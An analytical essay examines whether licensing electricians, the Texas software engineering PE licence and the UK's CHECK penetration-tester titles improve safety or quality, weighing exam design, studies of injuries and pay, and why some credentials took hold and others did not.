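An electrician who passed the exam on the 1996 code has since seen ten new editions. States rely mainly on continuing education to keep electricians up to date. In 2021, New Hampshire required electricians to take a 15-hour course on each new edition and submit proof in the edition's first year, according to New Hampshire Employment Security.

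Texas adopts each edition of the code late so that electricians and inspectors have time to learn the changes. TDLR's *Arc Flash Newsletter* (2025) gives this reason for setting the 2026 code's start date about a year after publication. The Texas city of Harker Heights held a class three months before that date. Its *2026 National Electrical Code (NEC) Changes* (2026) covers the first two chapters and leaves the third for another session.

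These courses deal with a real problem, but attendance is weaker evidence than an exam result. A new journeyperson has to prove that they can use the current code, while one with 30 years' experience may only have to prove that they attended a class on it.

### Written and practical tests

Someone can calculate the size of an electrical box correctly and still leave a loose wire inside it. A practical exam, in which the candidate does the wiring, can catch that mistake.

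Utah requires a practical exam even for people who will wire only houses. Electricians from other states must also take it unless Utah accepts their existing licence by endorsement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Apply for a Residential Journeyman Electrician License*.

Britain's practical assessment, the AM2, takes more than two days. The candidate installs several circuits in a workshop bay from drawings and a specification, inspects and tests them, and fills in the certificates. The candidate must also isolate a circuit safely and trace faults that the assessors have planted. Assessors mark the work against set criteria, and a short multiple-choice test covers the theory.

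Fault-finding is probably the part of the practical test that a written exam can least replace. A written question has to describe the symptoms, which gives away much of the diagnosis. In the test bay, the candidate has to decide what to measure and notice when a reading makes no sense.

Practical tests also have weaknesses. They require a workshop and an assessor's time, whereas Colorado charges $78 for an exam that a computer marks immediately. Assessors may disagree about whether work is neat enough. A candidate can build only a few things in two days, while 90 written questions can cover topics from swimming pools to motors.

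Practical exams may also have higher pass rates than written ones. In another trade, barbering, Texas publishes results for both kinds of exam. In fiscal 2025, 37% of attempts at the main written exam for barbers succeeded, compared with 90% of attempts at the practical, according to TDLR's *Exam Statistics*. But there were 2,972 attempts at the practical and 3,150 passes in the written exam, so most people who took the practical had probably already passed the written exam. The practical's pass rate may be higher partly because weaker candidates never took it.

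### From exam scores to safe work

PSI's *Electrician Examinations Candidate Information Bulletin* for Hawaii says a pass confirms "at least a minimum level of knowledge". In Colorado, PSI goes further and treats a pass as evidence of the competence needed for safe practice. The exam questions support the claim about knowledge fairly directly, but the claim about competence depends on whether people who score well also do safer work, and the Colorado bulletin gives no figures on that.

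A researcher could check whether the exam measures something that matters on the job by matching scores with later complaints, accidents and failed inspections. But people who never pass don't get a licence, so nobody can see how they would have worked with one. Researchers could partly address this by comparing electricians who passed on their first attempt with those who passed on their fifth. If those who took five attempts failed inspections more often, the exam would be measuring something that matters on the job. If the two groups did equally well, that would suggest the pass mark is higher than safety requires, or that the extra study had closed the gap.

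## Does licensing electricians make electrical work safer?

Licensing rules seem to raise electricians' pay, but researchers have found no convincing evidence that they reduce injuries or deaths among electricians. Very few have tried to measure whether licences prevent fires and shocks in customers' homes, which is the usual reason for requiring them.

### What else keeps wiring safe

Licensing is one of several safeguards against bad wiring. A study that doesn't account for the others may attribute their effects to licensing. It may also fail to detect the effect of licensing, because another safeguard would have caught the mistakes that licensing prevents.

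Most building work that involves new wiring needs a permit from the local authority, so that officials know the work is happening. An inspector usually visits twice, once while the cables and boxes are still visible and again when the job is finished. The electrician has to fix any faults the inspector finds. But inspectors can't see everything in a short visit, and they don't see unreported work at all.

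The Massachusetts Board of State Examiners of Electricians licenses electricians, settles their disagreements with inspectors, hears appeals against inspection decisions and helps investigate electrical fires. Under the Massachusetts Code (2006), the state fire marshal chaired the board and a local wiring inspector held one seat.

A good circuit breaker cuts the power to an overloaded circuit no matter who wired it. Before electricians install a breaker, switch or cable, a laboratory tests samples of the product against a published standard and lists it as approved if they pass. Laboratories usually also visit the factory from time to time to check that the maker hasn't changed the design.

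Contractors also have a financial reason to be careful. A firm may have to pay for a fire that its work causes, and *Chapter 141*, the Massachusetts law on electricians, has a section on liability for an employee's work. Workers' compensation insurance pays employees who get hurt on the job, and employers with worse safety records generally pay higher premiums. The economists Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that workers' compensation laws cut the rate of deaths at work by about a third.

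Workplace safety rules protect the electrician more than the customer. Between 1993 and 1996, new federal standards reduced work on live circuits, replaced many stepladders with aerial lifts and required firms to map underground utilities. The rate of injuries that kept electricians off work fell from 7.1 per 100 in 1995 to 3.5 in 1996. The drop was so sudden that it may partly reflect a change in the data. A state that tightened its licensing rules in 1995 could have seen injuries halve the next year even if the new rules had no effect.

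Inspection can also make a licence's effect harder to detect. Suppose licensed electricians leave a dangerous fault in four of every 100 jobs and unlicensed ones in eight, and inspectors catch three-quarters of the faults. That leaves one dangerous job in 100 from the licensed group and two from the unlicensed group. The licence still halves the danger, but researchers would need a lot of data to notice, especially since only some of those faults start fires.

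### Comparing each state with itself

The most direct evidence comes from an analysis of American electricians between 1992 and 2007. In that time, the number of states with a statewide licence rose from 38 to 45. The analysis scored these states by how many of five requirements they imposed: a minimum age or level of education, an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. The average score rose only slightly, from 2.11 to 2.38.

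This measure of strictness is crude because Texas's written exam, which candidates now fail about three times in four, would count for one point, the same as an exam that almost everyone passes.

The researchers compared these rules with injuries that kept people off work, from a survey of employers in 39 states; deaths at work in every state, from a national census; and electricians' pay, from a household survey.

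The main calculations compare each state with itself over time. Texas, for example, moved from local to state licensing in 2003. The researchers could take the change in its injury rate afterwards, subtract the change in states that kept the same rules, and treat the remainder as the effect of the new system. This accounts for permanent differences between states, such as climate, and for national changes, such as the drop in injuries in 1996. But if Texas had also hired more inspectors in 2003, the estimate would include any effect they had on injuries.

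Only seven states changed their type of regulation during the period, according to the researchers' records:

| Change | States |
|---|---|
| From local licences to a state licence | Delaware (2000), Kentucky (2001), Texas (2003), Iowa (2007) |
| From no licence to a state licence | Tennessee (2000), Louisiana (2004), Massachusetts (2007) |

Another eight states and the District of Columbia kept their state licences but changed at least one of the five requirements, which gives some more evidence about strictness.

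Several of these changes came too late to be very informative. Kleiner (2013) points out in *Stages of Occupational Regulation* that new licensing laws usually exempt existing practitioners, so their effects take years to appear. The data end in 2007. Iowa changed its system that year, and someone who began a four-year apprenticeship when Texas changed its system would have just finished.

The new licences were also fairly undemanding. Tennessee and Louisiana each introduced a written exam but none of the other four requirements. Their experience provides some evidence about the effect of adding an exam, but very little about the effect of a system that takes people from apprentice to master over eight years.

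### The mistake about Massachusetts

Massachusetts licensed electricians long before 2007. The state's library holds the *First Annual Report of the State Examiners of Electricians* (1916), which covers 1915. The Massachusetts Code of 2006 describes separate licences for master and journeyperson electricians, each requiring an exam before the state examiners, and sets renewal dates every three years from July 1989.

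The researchers therefore counted a licensed state as unlicensed for 15 of the 16 years they studied. Massachusetts didn't introduce licensing in 2007, so comparing the years before and after can't show what effect a licence has. If licences do make electricians safer, this mistake would tend to understate the benefit. The effect of the mistake is probably small, because only one year of data follows the supposed change. But Massachusetts is one of only three states that the researchers recorded as moving from no licence to a state licence.

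Arizona's score is also doubtful. Arizona is rated the strictest state, the only one with all five points, but it had no state journeyperson's licence in 2021, so the score may describe its licence for contractors instead.

### Pay

Local licensing was associated with about 12% higher pay, or roughly $2.50 an hour on the average wage of $21.13, after adjusting for state rules, age, education and union membership. State requirements for a minimum age or education, an apprenticeship or a written exam were each associated with about 6% to 8% higher pay.

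A state licence alone made no clear difference to electricians' earnings. Before the researchers accounted for union membership, electricians in states with a licence appeared to earn about 5% less than those in states without one. Afterwards, they appeared to earn about 5% more, and the difference shrank to about 1% once the calculation included local licences. Union members earned about 31% more than similar non-members, so even a small error in accounting for unions could distort the much smaller effect of a licence.

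Local licences may raise pay more than state ones because it is easier to limit competition in a small area. An electrician who needs a separate licence for each city can't easily move to wherever wages are rising. Local requirements can also be strict, and those in Cook County, which includes Chicago, are tougher than many states'. But the calculations compare each state with itself over time, so the 12% figure depends heavily on the four states that replaced local licences with a state one, and something else may have affected pay there.

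Higher pay can reflect either better work or a smaller supply of electricians. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model of the market for a licensed service. If training makes electricians better, customers want more of their work and are willing to pay more for it. If the licence only discourages people from entering the trade, the remaining electricians can charge more for the same work.

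The amount of work customers buy helps to separate these explanations. If a licence only restricts supply, customers buy less electrical work at the higher price, but if it also improves quality, extra demand can offset some or all of that loss. A pay rise alone therefore doesn't show whether wiring has improved or whether customers are getting a bad deal.

### Injuries and deaths among electricians

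The same researchers found no systematic effect of licensing on electricians' injuries or deaths. The table compares states with a state licence to states without one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

| Outcome | Average yearly rate, 1992–2007 | Best estimate of a state licence's effect | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries with time off work, per 100 electricians | About 4 | 0.2 fewer | 2.0 fewer to 1.7 more |
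| Deaths, per 10,000 electricians | About 2.2 | Less than 0.1 more | 1.0 fewer to 1.1 more |

The best estimate is that state licensing made almost no difference to injuries or deaths. But the data are also consistent with licensing having halved injuries and nearly halved deaths, or having made both much worse. The uncertainty is probably even greater, because this kind of calculation tends to understate it when only a few states change their rules.

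Stricter rules were associated with more reported injuries, about 1.1 more per 100 electricians for each extra point on the five-point scale. The researchers suggest that licensing makes firms report minor injuries more carefully. Deaths are much harder to leave unreported and showed no such increase, which supports that explanation. The link with injuries also disappeared when the researchers stopped comparing each state with itself, so it is weak evidence that strict licensing is dangerous.

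The results for practical exams are probably meaningless. States with a practical exam appeared to have 4.6 fewer injuries per 100 electricians, which is more than the average rate. They also appeared to have 5.8 more deaths per 10,000, which is well over twice the average rate. In the researchers' records, only Alabama and Arizona had a practical exam, and both had one throughout the period. With no before and after to compare, researchers can't separate the exam's effect from that of anything else unusual about the two states.

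Most of the injuries had little to do with electricity. The five most common causes were lifting, falling off a ladder, bending or crawling, walking into something, and getting hit by a tool that slipped. An apprentice who knows the electrical code can still hurt their back lifting cable. Deaths are a better measure of what a licence is meant to prevent, since contact with electricity caused just over half of them. But there are too few deaths to detect a modest effect.

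The data also include people who install power lines, some of whom, such as those in Utah, don't need an electrician's licence. Overhead power lines caused 18% of the deaths in the data. Even a much harder electricians' exam might not prevent any deaths among people who don't have to take it.

Licensing had no general effect on how long people stayed off work either, across 20,745 injury cases. The researchers also found no sign that high injury rates had led states to pass licensing laws, which could have made licensing look less effective than it was.

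On this evidence, licensing looks unlikely to prevent a very large share of deaths among electricians, such as three-quarters. A smaller but still valuable benefit is quite possible, since these data almost certainly wouldn't show an effect as small as preventing one death in ten.

### Fewer electricians and more amateurs

Licensing could make homes more dangerous even if it improves every electrician's work. If it raises prices, some householders will do their own wiring (which many states allow), hire an unlicensed handyman or leave an old fault unrepaired.

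Suppose licensing halves the number of dangerous faults that professionals leave, from two in every 1,000 jobs to one, while amateurs leave 20. If amateurs do 10% of the jobs before licensing, there are 3.8 dangerous faults per 1,000 jobs overall. If higher prices then push the amateurs' share above about 15%, the overall rate rises. In this invented example, a fairly small shift towards amateur work could cancel out a large improvement in professional work.

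The economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston tested this possibility in 1981 by comparing states. They found that states with stricter licensing tended to have fewer electricians and more accidental electrocutions. Living Economics, an educational website, reports that electrocution rates in the seven strictest states were up to ten times the average. The suggested explanation is the same shift towards amateur work.

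Stokes (2014) used the finding in *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, his testimony to the state's legislators. He was then an analyst at the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank. He also pointed to a similar pattern in dentistry, where states with stricter licensing had more people with poor dental hygiene.

Militzer, a master electrician and union member in St Louis County, argues that Missouri should instead license all electricians and inspectors, to prevent fires and electrocutions. Electricians tend to agree that amateurs are dangerous. EC&M's *House of Corrections* quotes one who wondered how many houses had burned down because of do-it-yourself wiring. If amateur work is as dangerous as that electrician suggests, any rule that encourages more of it needs a large safety benefit to compensate.

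Carroll and Gaston's finding is a reason to take this danger seriously, but their paper is 45 years old and can't show how large the danger is today. Since it was published, devices that cut the power within a fraction of a second when current leaks through a person have become common in American kitchens and bathrooms. An amateur's mistake is therefore less likely to kill someone than it was in the 1970s.

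Differences in safety between states may also have causes other than licensing. A rural state may have more farm machinery near overhead lines, and so more electrocutions, whatever its licensing rules. Deaths are also rare enough that a state averaging one electrocution a year will sometimes have three by chance.

The reported difference is suspiciously large. Many electrocutions involve power lines, tools or appliances rather than house wiring, so do-it-yourself work could raise the total tenfold only if amateurs in the strictest states did an enormous amount of extra wiring. Something else about those states probably explains much of the gap.

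Licensing's effect on the number of electricians is more plausible than its effect on deaths. An apprenticeship of several years discourages some people, and a difficult exam stops others. The economist Jeffrey Perloff found in 1980 that state rules made the supply of electricians respond very little to changes in pay, less than the supply of plumbers or labourers, so when building booms, wages rise but few new electricians appear. Licensing probably reduces the number of electricians, but these studies don't give a reliable estimate of how large the reduction is today.

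### Why states license occupations

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues studied licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 and found that states introduced them for a mixture of motives. If states had introduced licences only in response to accidents, that would be indirect evidence that licences do some good.

States are more likely to regulate occupations that pose more danger to the public. One measure of this danger is based on how serious a worker's mistakes could be and how often the worker has to make decisions. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. Occupations with riskier tasks also tended to come under regulation earlier.

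Existing workers' interests also influence whether states regulate an occupation. When a professional association formed in a state, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years. That figure is an average for nine occupations, including doctors, lawyers and estate agents but not electricians, so electricians' unions may not have had the same success.

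Greater competition from immigrants also made states more likely to regulate an occupation. Carollo and colleagues measured this competition by estimating how many European immigrants each occupation in each state could expect, based on where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled and what jobs they usually did. Counting the immigrants who actually arrived would have been less reliable, since some may have stayed away because of the licensing rules.

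States also copy their neighbours. Before 1940, a typical state that hadn't yet regulated an occupation had about a 1.9% chance of doing so in any given year. That chance was about 2.8 percentage points higher if all its neighbours had already done so. A state can therefore adopt licensing without having had an unusual number of accidents.

States almost never repeal licensing laws. Fewer than 5% of the laws studied were permanently repealed, some of them after the occupation had almost disappeared. States eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules, such as registration and certification, with licensing.

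Electricians' licences may still be necessary, since a rule that a trade campaigned for out of self-interest can still prevent fires. But the fact that 45 states had licences by 2007 isn't good evidence that licences work, because states had several other reasons to adopt them and rarely reconsidered.

### Fires and shocks in customers' homes

Studies of other occupations have mostly found that licensing raises prices more than it improves quality. In a 1990 review for the US Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster concluded that licensing frequently raises prices and that many of the restrictions don't seem to improve services. The Upjohn Institute's *Occupational Regulation & Licensing* summarises Kleiner's research in similar terms. An Obama administration review, quoted by the Mackinac Center, found a link between stricter licensing and better quality in only two of 12 studies.

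Home repairs seem to fit this pattern. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2024) studied an online marketplace for hiring tradespeople to do household jobs. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers did not give higher ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

Customer ratings are useful evidence of what customers notice, such as punctuality and politeness. They are much weaker evidence of electrical safety, including the risk of fire, because customers usually write reviews within days, long before most hidden faults would show.

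Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) tried to weigh all the costs and benefits of licensing. They looked at occupations that some states license and others don't, and used differences in pay, hours and employment to infer how much customers valued the licence. They estimated that licensing an occupation destroyed, on average, about 12% of the total value that workers and customers gained from it. Customers valued licensed workers more, but this made up for only about 80% of the increase in prices.

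There are good reasons not to apply that 12% to electricians. According to Carollo and colleagues, Kleiner and Soltas found better results for occupations that many states license, and electricians are one of these. Customers' willingness to pay is also a poor measure of the value of safe wiring, because they can't judge the work and have little reason to pay for their neighbours' safety.

The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Electrical Fires (2009-2011)* (2014) estimated that fire departments received reports of about 25,900 electrical fires in residential buildings each year. In Ontario, wiring and electrical equipment cause an average of 453 residential fires and three deaths a year, according to the Electrical Safety Authority's *Residential fires linked to electrical wiring and equipment* (2025).

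Researchers could probably detect a new rule's effect on electrical fires in Ontario, but not its effect on deaths. If the rule cut both by a fifth, there would be about 90 fewer fires a year, while chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about 20. Deaths would fall from about 30 in a decade to 24, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

The harder problem is finding out who was responsible for a fire. An electrical fire may start in a circuit that an electrician wired badly last year, in one that an amateur altered in 1985, or in a heater that the owner plugged into a worn socket. Licensing electricians can prevent only the first kind of fire. Investigators would have to identify the fault, date it and find out who did the work, often from what the fire left behind.

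Scotland's government encountered this lack of evidence when it considered whether to regulate electricians. It commissioned the research firm Pye Tait to assess the evidence and the case for regulation. For the resulting report, *Regulation of electricians in Scotland*, the firm gathered existing research on faulty wiring in homes and asked the public and the trade for more evidence. Of 54 respondents who weren't electricians, 76% thought that faulty installations posed a high risk to people's safety, most often because of fire.

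That result shows that people worry about bad wiring, but not how often it hurts anyone or whether a licence would help. The respondents may not be typical, since the Scottish Government explains that several trade bodies had promoted the survey to their members and on social media. People who have had trouble with an electrician are also more likely to answer such a survey.

Defenders of licensing can fairly say that nobody has properly studied whether it improves safety. Even the Mackinac Center, a critic of licensing, says that only a few studies examine its effects on public health or safety.

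Licensing has prevented deaths in at least one occupation. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against many licensing laws, includes research on American midwives in the early 20th century in *Appendix C*, its list of studies. Fewer mothers died where states and cities required midwives to hold a licence. The list also includes a study that found licensing accountants had no effect on quality.

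Any effect of licensing on safety was probably easier to detect in midwifery than it would be in electrical work. Deaths in childbirth were common then, and midwives often had nobody working with them who could catch a mistake. An inspector or a circuit breaker can catch an electrician's mistake before it hurts anyone. So licensing may add less safety in electrical work than it did in midwifery, even if it makes electricians just as careful.

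However, a lack of good data doesn't justify every requirement. Making apprentices spend four years qualifying definitely burdens them, and probably their customers too, so a state that does this ought to have some evidence that four years prevents more fires than two. States could start collecting it quite cheaply by recording the licence grade of whoever did each job that fails inspection. Researchers have not yet shown whether licensing electricians makes the public safer.

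## What happened when software engineers and security testers were given credentials?

Computing has had at least two personal credentialing schemes, with very different results. In the United States, the national exam for licensing software engineers drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings and ended two years later. In Britain, anyone who tests the security of certain government systems must now hold a professional title, although the body responsible for the titles still depends on public money.

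### Texas licenses software engineers

An American professional engineer, or PE, holds a state licence to use that title and offer engineering services to the public. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the requirements in the profession's model law, most of which are similar to those for electricians. A candidate needs an accredited four-year degree, a pass in an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of experience, a pass in a second exam on professional practice, and recommendations from other PEs.

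Texas opened this licence to software engineers in June 1998, hoping to improve how people learned and practised software development. At first, experienced engineers could qualify without an exam. Texas ended that exemption in 2006, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers article *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). No software exam existed yet, so for the next seven years applicants had to pass one in another branch of engineering.

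The Texas board had asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help work out what a software exam should require. The ACM refused. In May 1999 its council opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to fix problems with software quality. In June 2000 the ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

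According to *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002), the council opposed licensing mainly because it expected people to treat a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could produce consistently reliable software. It thought the field was too immature for anyone to give that assurance. A state promises much less when it licenses an electrician, since it vouches only for minimum competence.

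### The objections to an exam

Knight and Leveson chaired an ACM task force on licensing the people who write safety-critical software, such as the software in medical implants. They doubted that any exam the licensing system allowed could test that skill. Candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking, so NCEES, the council that writes the PE exams, had switched to multiple choice, in which one answer must be right and the others demonstrably wrong. Such questions are fairly easy to write about the electrical code, but much harder to write about whether a team has thought of every way a radiotherapy machine could overdose a patient.

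Updating an exam also took about three years, which Knight and Leveson considered too slow for computing. Electrical exams change about as slowly, but so does the electrical code, so the exams can keep up with it.

A more basic problem was that software engineers had no agreed body of knowledge about safety. An IEEE committee was writing down what every software engineer should know but deliberately left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require. An exam based on its work would therefore have omitted the knowledge that mattered most to the public.

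The pass mark was also hard to set. Employers were short of software engineers, so Knight and Leveson thought nobody would accept an exam that excluded many of them. But an exam that most people could pass would do little for safety.

They also asked whom a state would license, since a large system involves people who write requirements, design, code, test and manage. They weaken this objection themselves by explaining that when engineers submit road plans to a state agency, only the person who authorises the plans needs a licence, however many people worked on them. A state could have required one licensed engineer to sign for each safety-critical program, much as Utah requires an electrical contractor to have one licensed master.

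Licensing would also have exposed software engineers to malpractice suits. American courts had consistently rejected such claims because software engineering wasn't a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would decide what counted as good practice, and noted that malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. A patient hurt by faulty software might welcome being able to sue the engineer, though the patient could already sue the manufacturer.

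Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued instead that the usual reasons for licensing a profession applied to the people who wrote software, because software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft. Parnas was right that such software could be dangerous, but the danger didn't give any particular engineer a reason to apply for a licence.

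### An exam with 81 candidates

Supporters of licensing eventually produced the exam that Texas lacked. The Texas board joined NSPE and two IEEE organisations to promote it, and ten state licensing boards sent letters of support. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton surveyed practitioners and used the results to decide what the exam should cover (*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*). In another survey, two-thirds of software engineers working in industry supported a licensing exam, according to NSPE's *Software Engineering PE Exam Set to Launch in 2013* (2012).

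The software engineering exam opened in April 2013 and ran once a year. In April 2015 only 18 people took it, while 1,464 took the exams in electrical and computer engineering, according to Behnke, Barrett and Laplante. First-time candidates passed at similar rates, 67% in software and 63% in electrical and computer engineering.

In 2018 NCEES announced it would drop the software exam after the April 2019 sitting. Its rules require a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates across two consecutive sittings. The reviewers considered the exam's history, "the low candidate population" and the chances of attracting more people. The first five sittings had drawn about 16 candidates a year, and 19 people had registered for the sixth. NCEES didn't criticise the exam's content in the announcement.

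NCEES had already dropped its exams for aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramics engineers because too few people took them. But software engineering is a far larger occupation than the number of people taking its exam suggested. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 55 for the naval architecture and marine engineering exam.

### Why so few people took it

The obvious explanations are that no law required most software engineers to hold the licence, employers didn't ask for it, and the field had no agreed body of knowledge.

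The lack of an agreed body of knowledge helps explain why the ACM refused to take part, but not why so few candidates came. Supporters did manage to write an exam, and candidates passed it at about the same rate as electrical engineers passed theirs. If the content had been the main problem, more people would presumably have signed up and then failed or complained. Knight and Leveson may still have been right that such an exam couldn't identify who writes safe software, but that would have been very hard to test with only 81 candidates.

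The lack of a legal duty to be licensed explains much more. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company, so Knight and Leveson predicted that virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software would escape the requirement. Tim Miller, the director of exam services at NCEES, similarly told NSPE in 2018 that it is hard to get people to take a profession's exam when state boards don't regulate the profession. He also suggested that few software graduates were taking the fundamentals exam, which comes first.

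But the exemption covers electrical engineers too, and their exams drew about 80 times as many people in 2015. This is probably because some electrical engineers design power systems for buildings, and state agencies want a licensed engineer to authorise those plans. Software engineers had very little work of this kind. Only about 10% of electrical engineers held a licence in 2001, but that was enough to keep their exams going.

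Texas employers seem not to have asked for the licence, though they could have chosen to, as they often do with degrees. Kennedy and Vardi (2002), in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, reported that the licence had "practically no effect" after four years. Graduates working in the Texas software industry told them it was basically invisible, and no student had asked them about it. Both professors had been sceptical of the licence from the start, and their evidence comes from one university, but the later exam numbers support their account.

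Kennedy and Vardi thought this made sense because the companies that hire independent software developers can tell a professional from a charlatan without the state's help. That may be true, but it doesn't protect a patient who depends on a company's software.

The American experience doesn't fully separate the legal explanation from the commercial one, because a legal duty would have made employers want licensed engineers. Without that duty, employers had little reason to ask for a licence that almost nobody held, so engineers had little reason to get one. The survey that found strong support for an exam was a poor guide to demand, because respondents could support an exam without being willing to spend the years it takes to get the licence.

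### Titles for Britain's security testers

A penetration tester attacks a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a scheme called CHECK, under which approved companies test government systems and critical infrastructure.

CHECK has always required testers to pass exams, which CREST and The Cyber Scheme now provide. The NCSC changed the rule in November 2024, and its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires testers to hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a royal charter to set standards for the profession. The UK government has since used these titles as a partial model for an AI assurance profession.

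The Council awards four titles:

| Title | Typical holder in security testing | Role in CHECK | Technical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | Someone ready for, or already in, a first security job | None | No set exam |
| Practitioner | A tester who works under a team leader | Team member | CREST's CRT or an approved equivalent |
| Principal | A team leader with less than three years' experience as one | Team leader | CREST's CCT, in infrastructure or web applications, or an approved equivalent |
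| Chartered | A more experienced team leader | Team leader | Same as for Principal |

Team leaders had to reach at least Principal level by 31 March 2025. Existing team members had until 31 March 2026 to reach at least Practitioner level, while new members needed that title before joining.

According to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, security testers must hold both a title and a current technical certificate. They must pass a recognised exam every three years to keep the title, and complete 75 hours of professional development over the same period. These rules are stricter than those for most American electricians, who don't have to retake an exam.

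### How the Council's assessors judge competence

Much of the technical exam is practical. Candidates attack computers that the examiners have set up with known weaknesses, so the examiners can check what each person found and missed.

The rest of the assessment covers communication, integrity, professional commitment and leadership. Applicants submit written evidence, and then either an experienced tester interviews them or someone else vouches for them in writing. The whole process takes about eight weeks for people who have already passed the exam, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*.

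The written statement looks like the weakest part. The organisation that provides it must have signed a code of conduct or ethics, but CREST's application form asks for a recommendation from the applicant's employer. An employer that will lose government work if its tester doesn't get the title has an obvious reason to write a favourable one.

Assessors expect more at each higher level. A Principal tester must be able to plan a test of a large or complex system and present the findings to senior managers. A Chartered tester must be able to plan any kind of test, make sure the whole team keeps good records, and explain the findings to a company's board.

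To meet the UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment*, a tester must have thorough knowledge of at least 80% of the required competences and acceptable knowledge of the rest. Unlike a candidate in Colorado's electrical exam, a tester therefore can't make up for knowing nothing about one subject by being strong in another.

### From a personal title to a signed report

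To test a government system, a tester with the right title must also work for an NCSC-approved company and hold at least Security Check clearance, a level of government vetting that normally gives access to secret material.

The company itself must have at least one team leader who is a permanent employee, according to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme* (2025). It must also hold a certificate for the security of its own network. It must name who is responsible for the service and who is responsible for its technical quality, and one person can hold both roles.

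Each test has a primary team leader who is qualified for the kind of system being tested. Someone who passed the exam on web applications can't lead a test of network infrastructure without also passing the infrastructure exam. The American PE licence is much looser. In most states it covers engineering in general, and engineers must judge for themselves which work they are competent to do.

The primary team leader is responsible for the team's actions and advice, must be reachable throughout the test and signs the report. When the team tests a network, the NCSC requires it, at a minimum, to map the devices, find the open connections, identify the services behind them, look for weaknesses, exploit them and see what an intruder could do next. Testers may use automated scanners, but they fail the standard if they rely on them heavily without interpreting the results properly.

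Some of the rules stop a customer from quietly narrowing the test. If the customer asks for a test that won't reveal how vulnerable the system is, the testing company must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record both the advice and the decision. It must also list any restrictions the customer imposed, so later readers can see which parts of the system the testers weren't allowed to test.

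The NCSC checks the testers' work by reading their reports. Every contract must allow the company to give the NCSC a copy, and customers must keep any report with a security marking and supply it on request. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, a guide on the website of the testing firm Pen Test Partners, told testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews. Reports from real jobs are better evidence than a sample submitted with an application, because a company can choose its best work for the sample.

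### The cost, the numbers and the deadlines

An application through CREST costs £560 for members and £800 for non-members, plus tax. The fee covers the assessment and registration but not the technical exam.

More than 1,000 people were on the Council's register by April 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*). The register also includes other specialists, such as auditors and people who respond to attacks, so the number of testers with a title must be smaller.

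The Council added 386 people in the year that ended with the team leaders' deadline, up from 231 the year before. According to the UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025), most came through pilot schemes, government-funded routes or becoming assessors. The NCSC helped fund 196 people, and another government fund helped 110. Few people came any other way, so voluntary demand for the titles seems weak, as it was for the American licence.

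Testers who missed their deadline lost the right to work on CHECK tests until they obtained the title. Neither the NCSC nor the Council seems to have published how many people this affected, so it is hard to tell whether the new rule removed weak testers, delayed good ones or mostly created paperwork.

The register grew more slowly than the Council had forecast, partly because the bodies that assess applicants had too few assessors. The accounts also mention concerns about the quality of the assessors and their assessments, which is a serious problem for an organisation that exists to vouch for people's competence. The Council planned a full review of quality for 2025–26.

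The Council also has a funding problem. Most of its income came from a government grant that will shrink over three years. In March 2026 its auditors warned of a material uncertainty that could cast significant doubt on its ability to keep operating.

Writing the titles into law could increase demand. In January 2026 the UK Cyber Security Council asked Parliament to amend a cyber security bill so that companies and regulators would have to consider the titles when judging whether staff were competent. The covering letter came from the address of The Cyber Scheme, which assesses applicants and would get more business if the titles spread, though the proposal could still be good.

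### Do titled testers find more faults?

The NCSC's standard, the Council's accounts and its submission to Parliament contain no evidence that titled testers find more weaknesses than other testers. Such evidence would have been very useful in the submission.

Even a careful comparison might show little difference, because CHECK testers already had to pass a technical exam before the titles existed. The title mainly added an assessment of qualities such as communication and leadership, which could lead to clearer reports without helping testers find more faults.

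Researchers could more easily test whether the exam identifies better testers. They could build a network with 40 planted weaknesses, give copies to certified and uncertified testers with similar experience, and count how many each tester finds. The experiment might take only a few weeks, far less than a study of electrical fires. Its main limitation is that researchers can plant only known weaknesses, whereas a real attacker may find a new one.

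### What the testers had that the software engineers lacked

The most important difference was that security testers had a buyer that insisted on the credential. According to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), CHECK is mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data. Testers who wanted that work had to get a title by a fixed date, while most American software engineers lost nothing by ignoring the PE licence. CHECK suggests that a credential can take hold without a licensing law if a large enough customer demands it.

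The NCSC's expertise also helped. A government department may be no better at judging a penetration test than a householder is at judging wiring, but the NCSC can set the standard and read the reports on the department's behalf. American software engineers had no equivalent customer.

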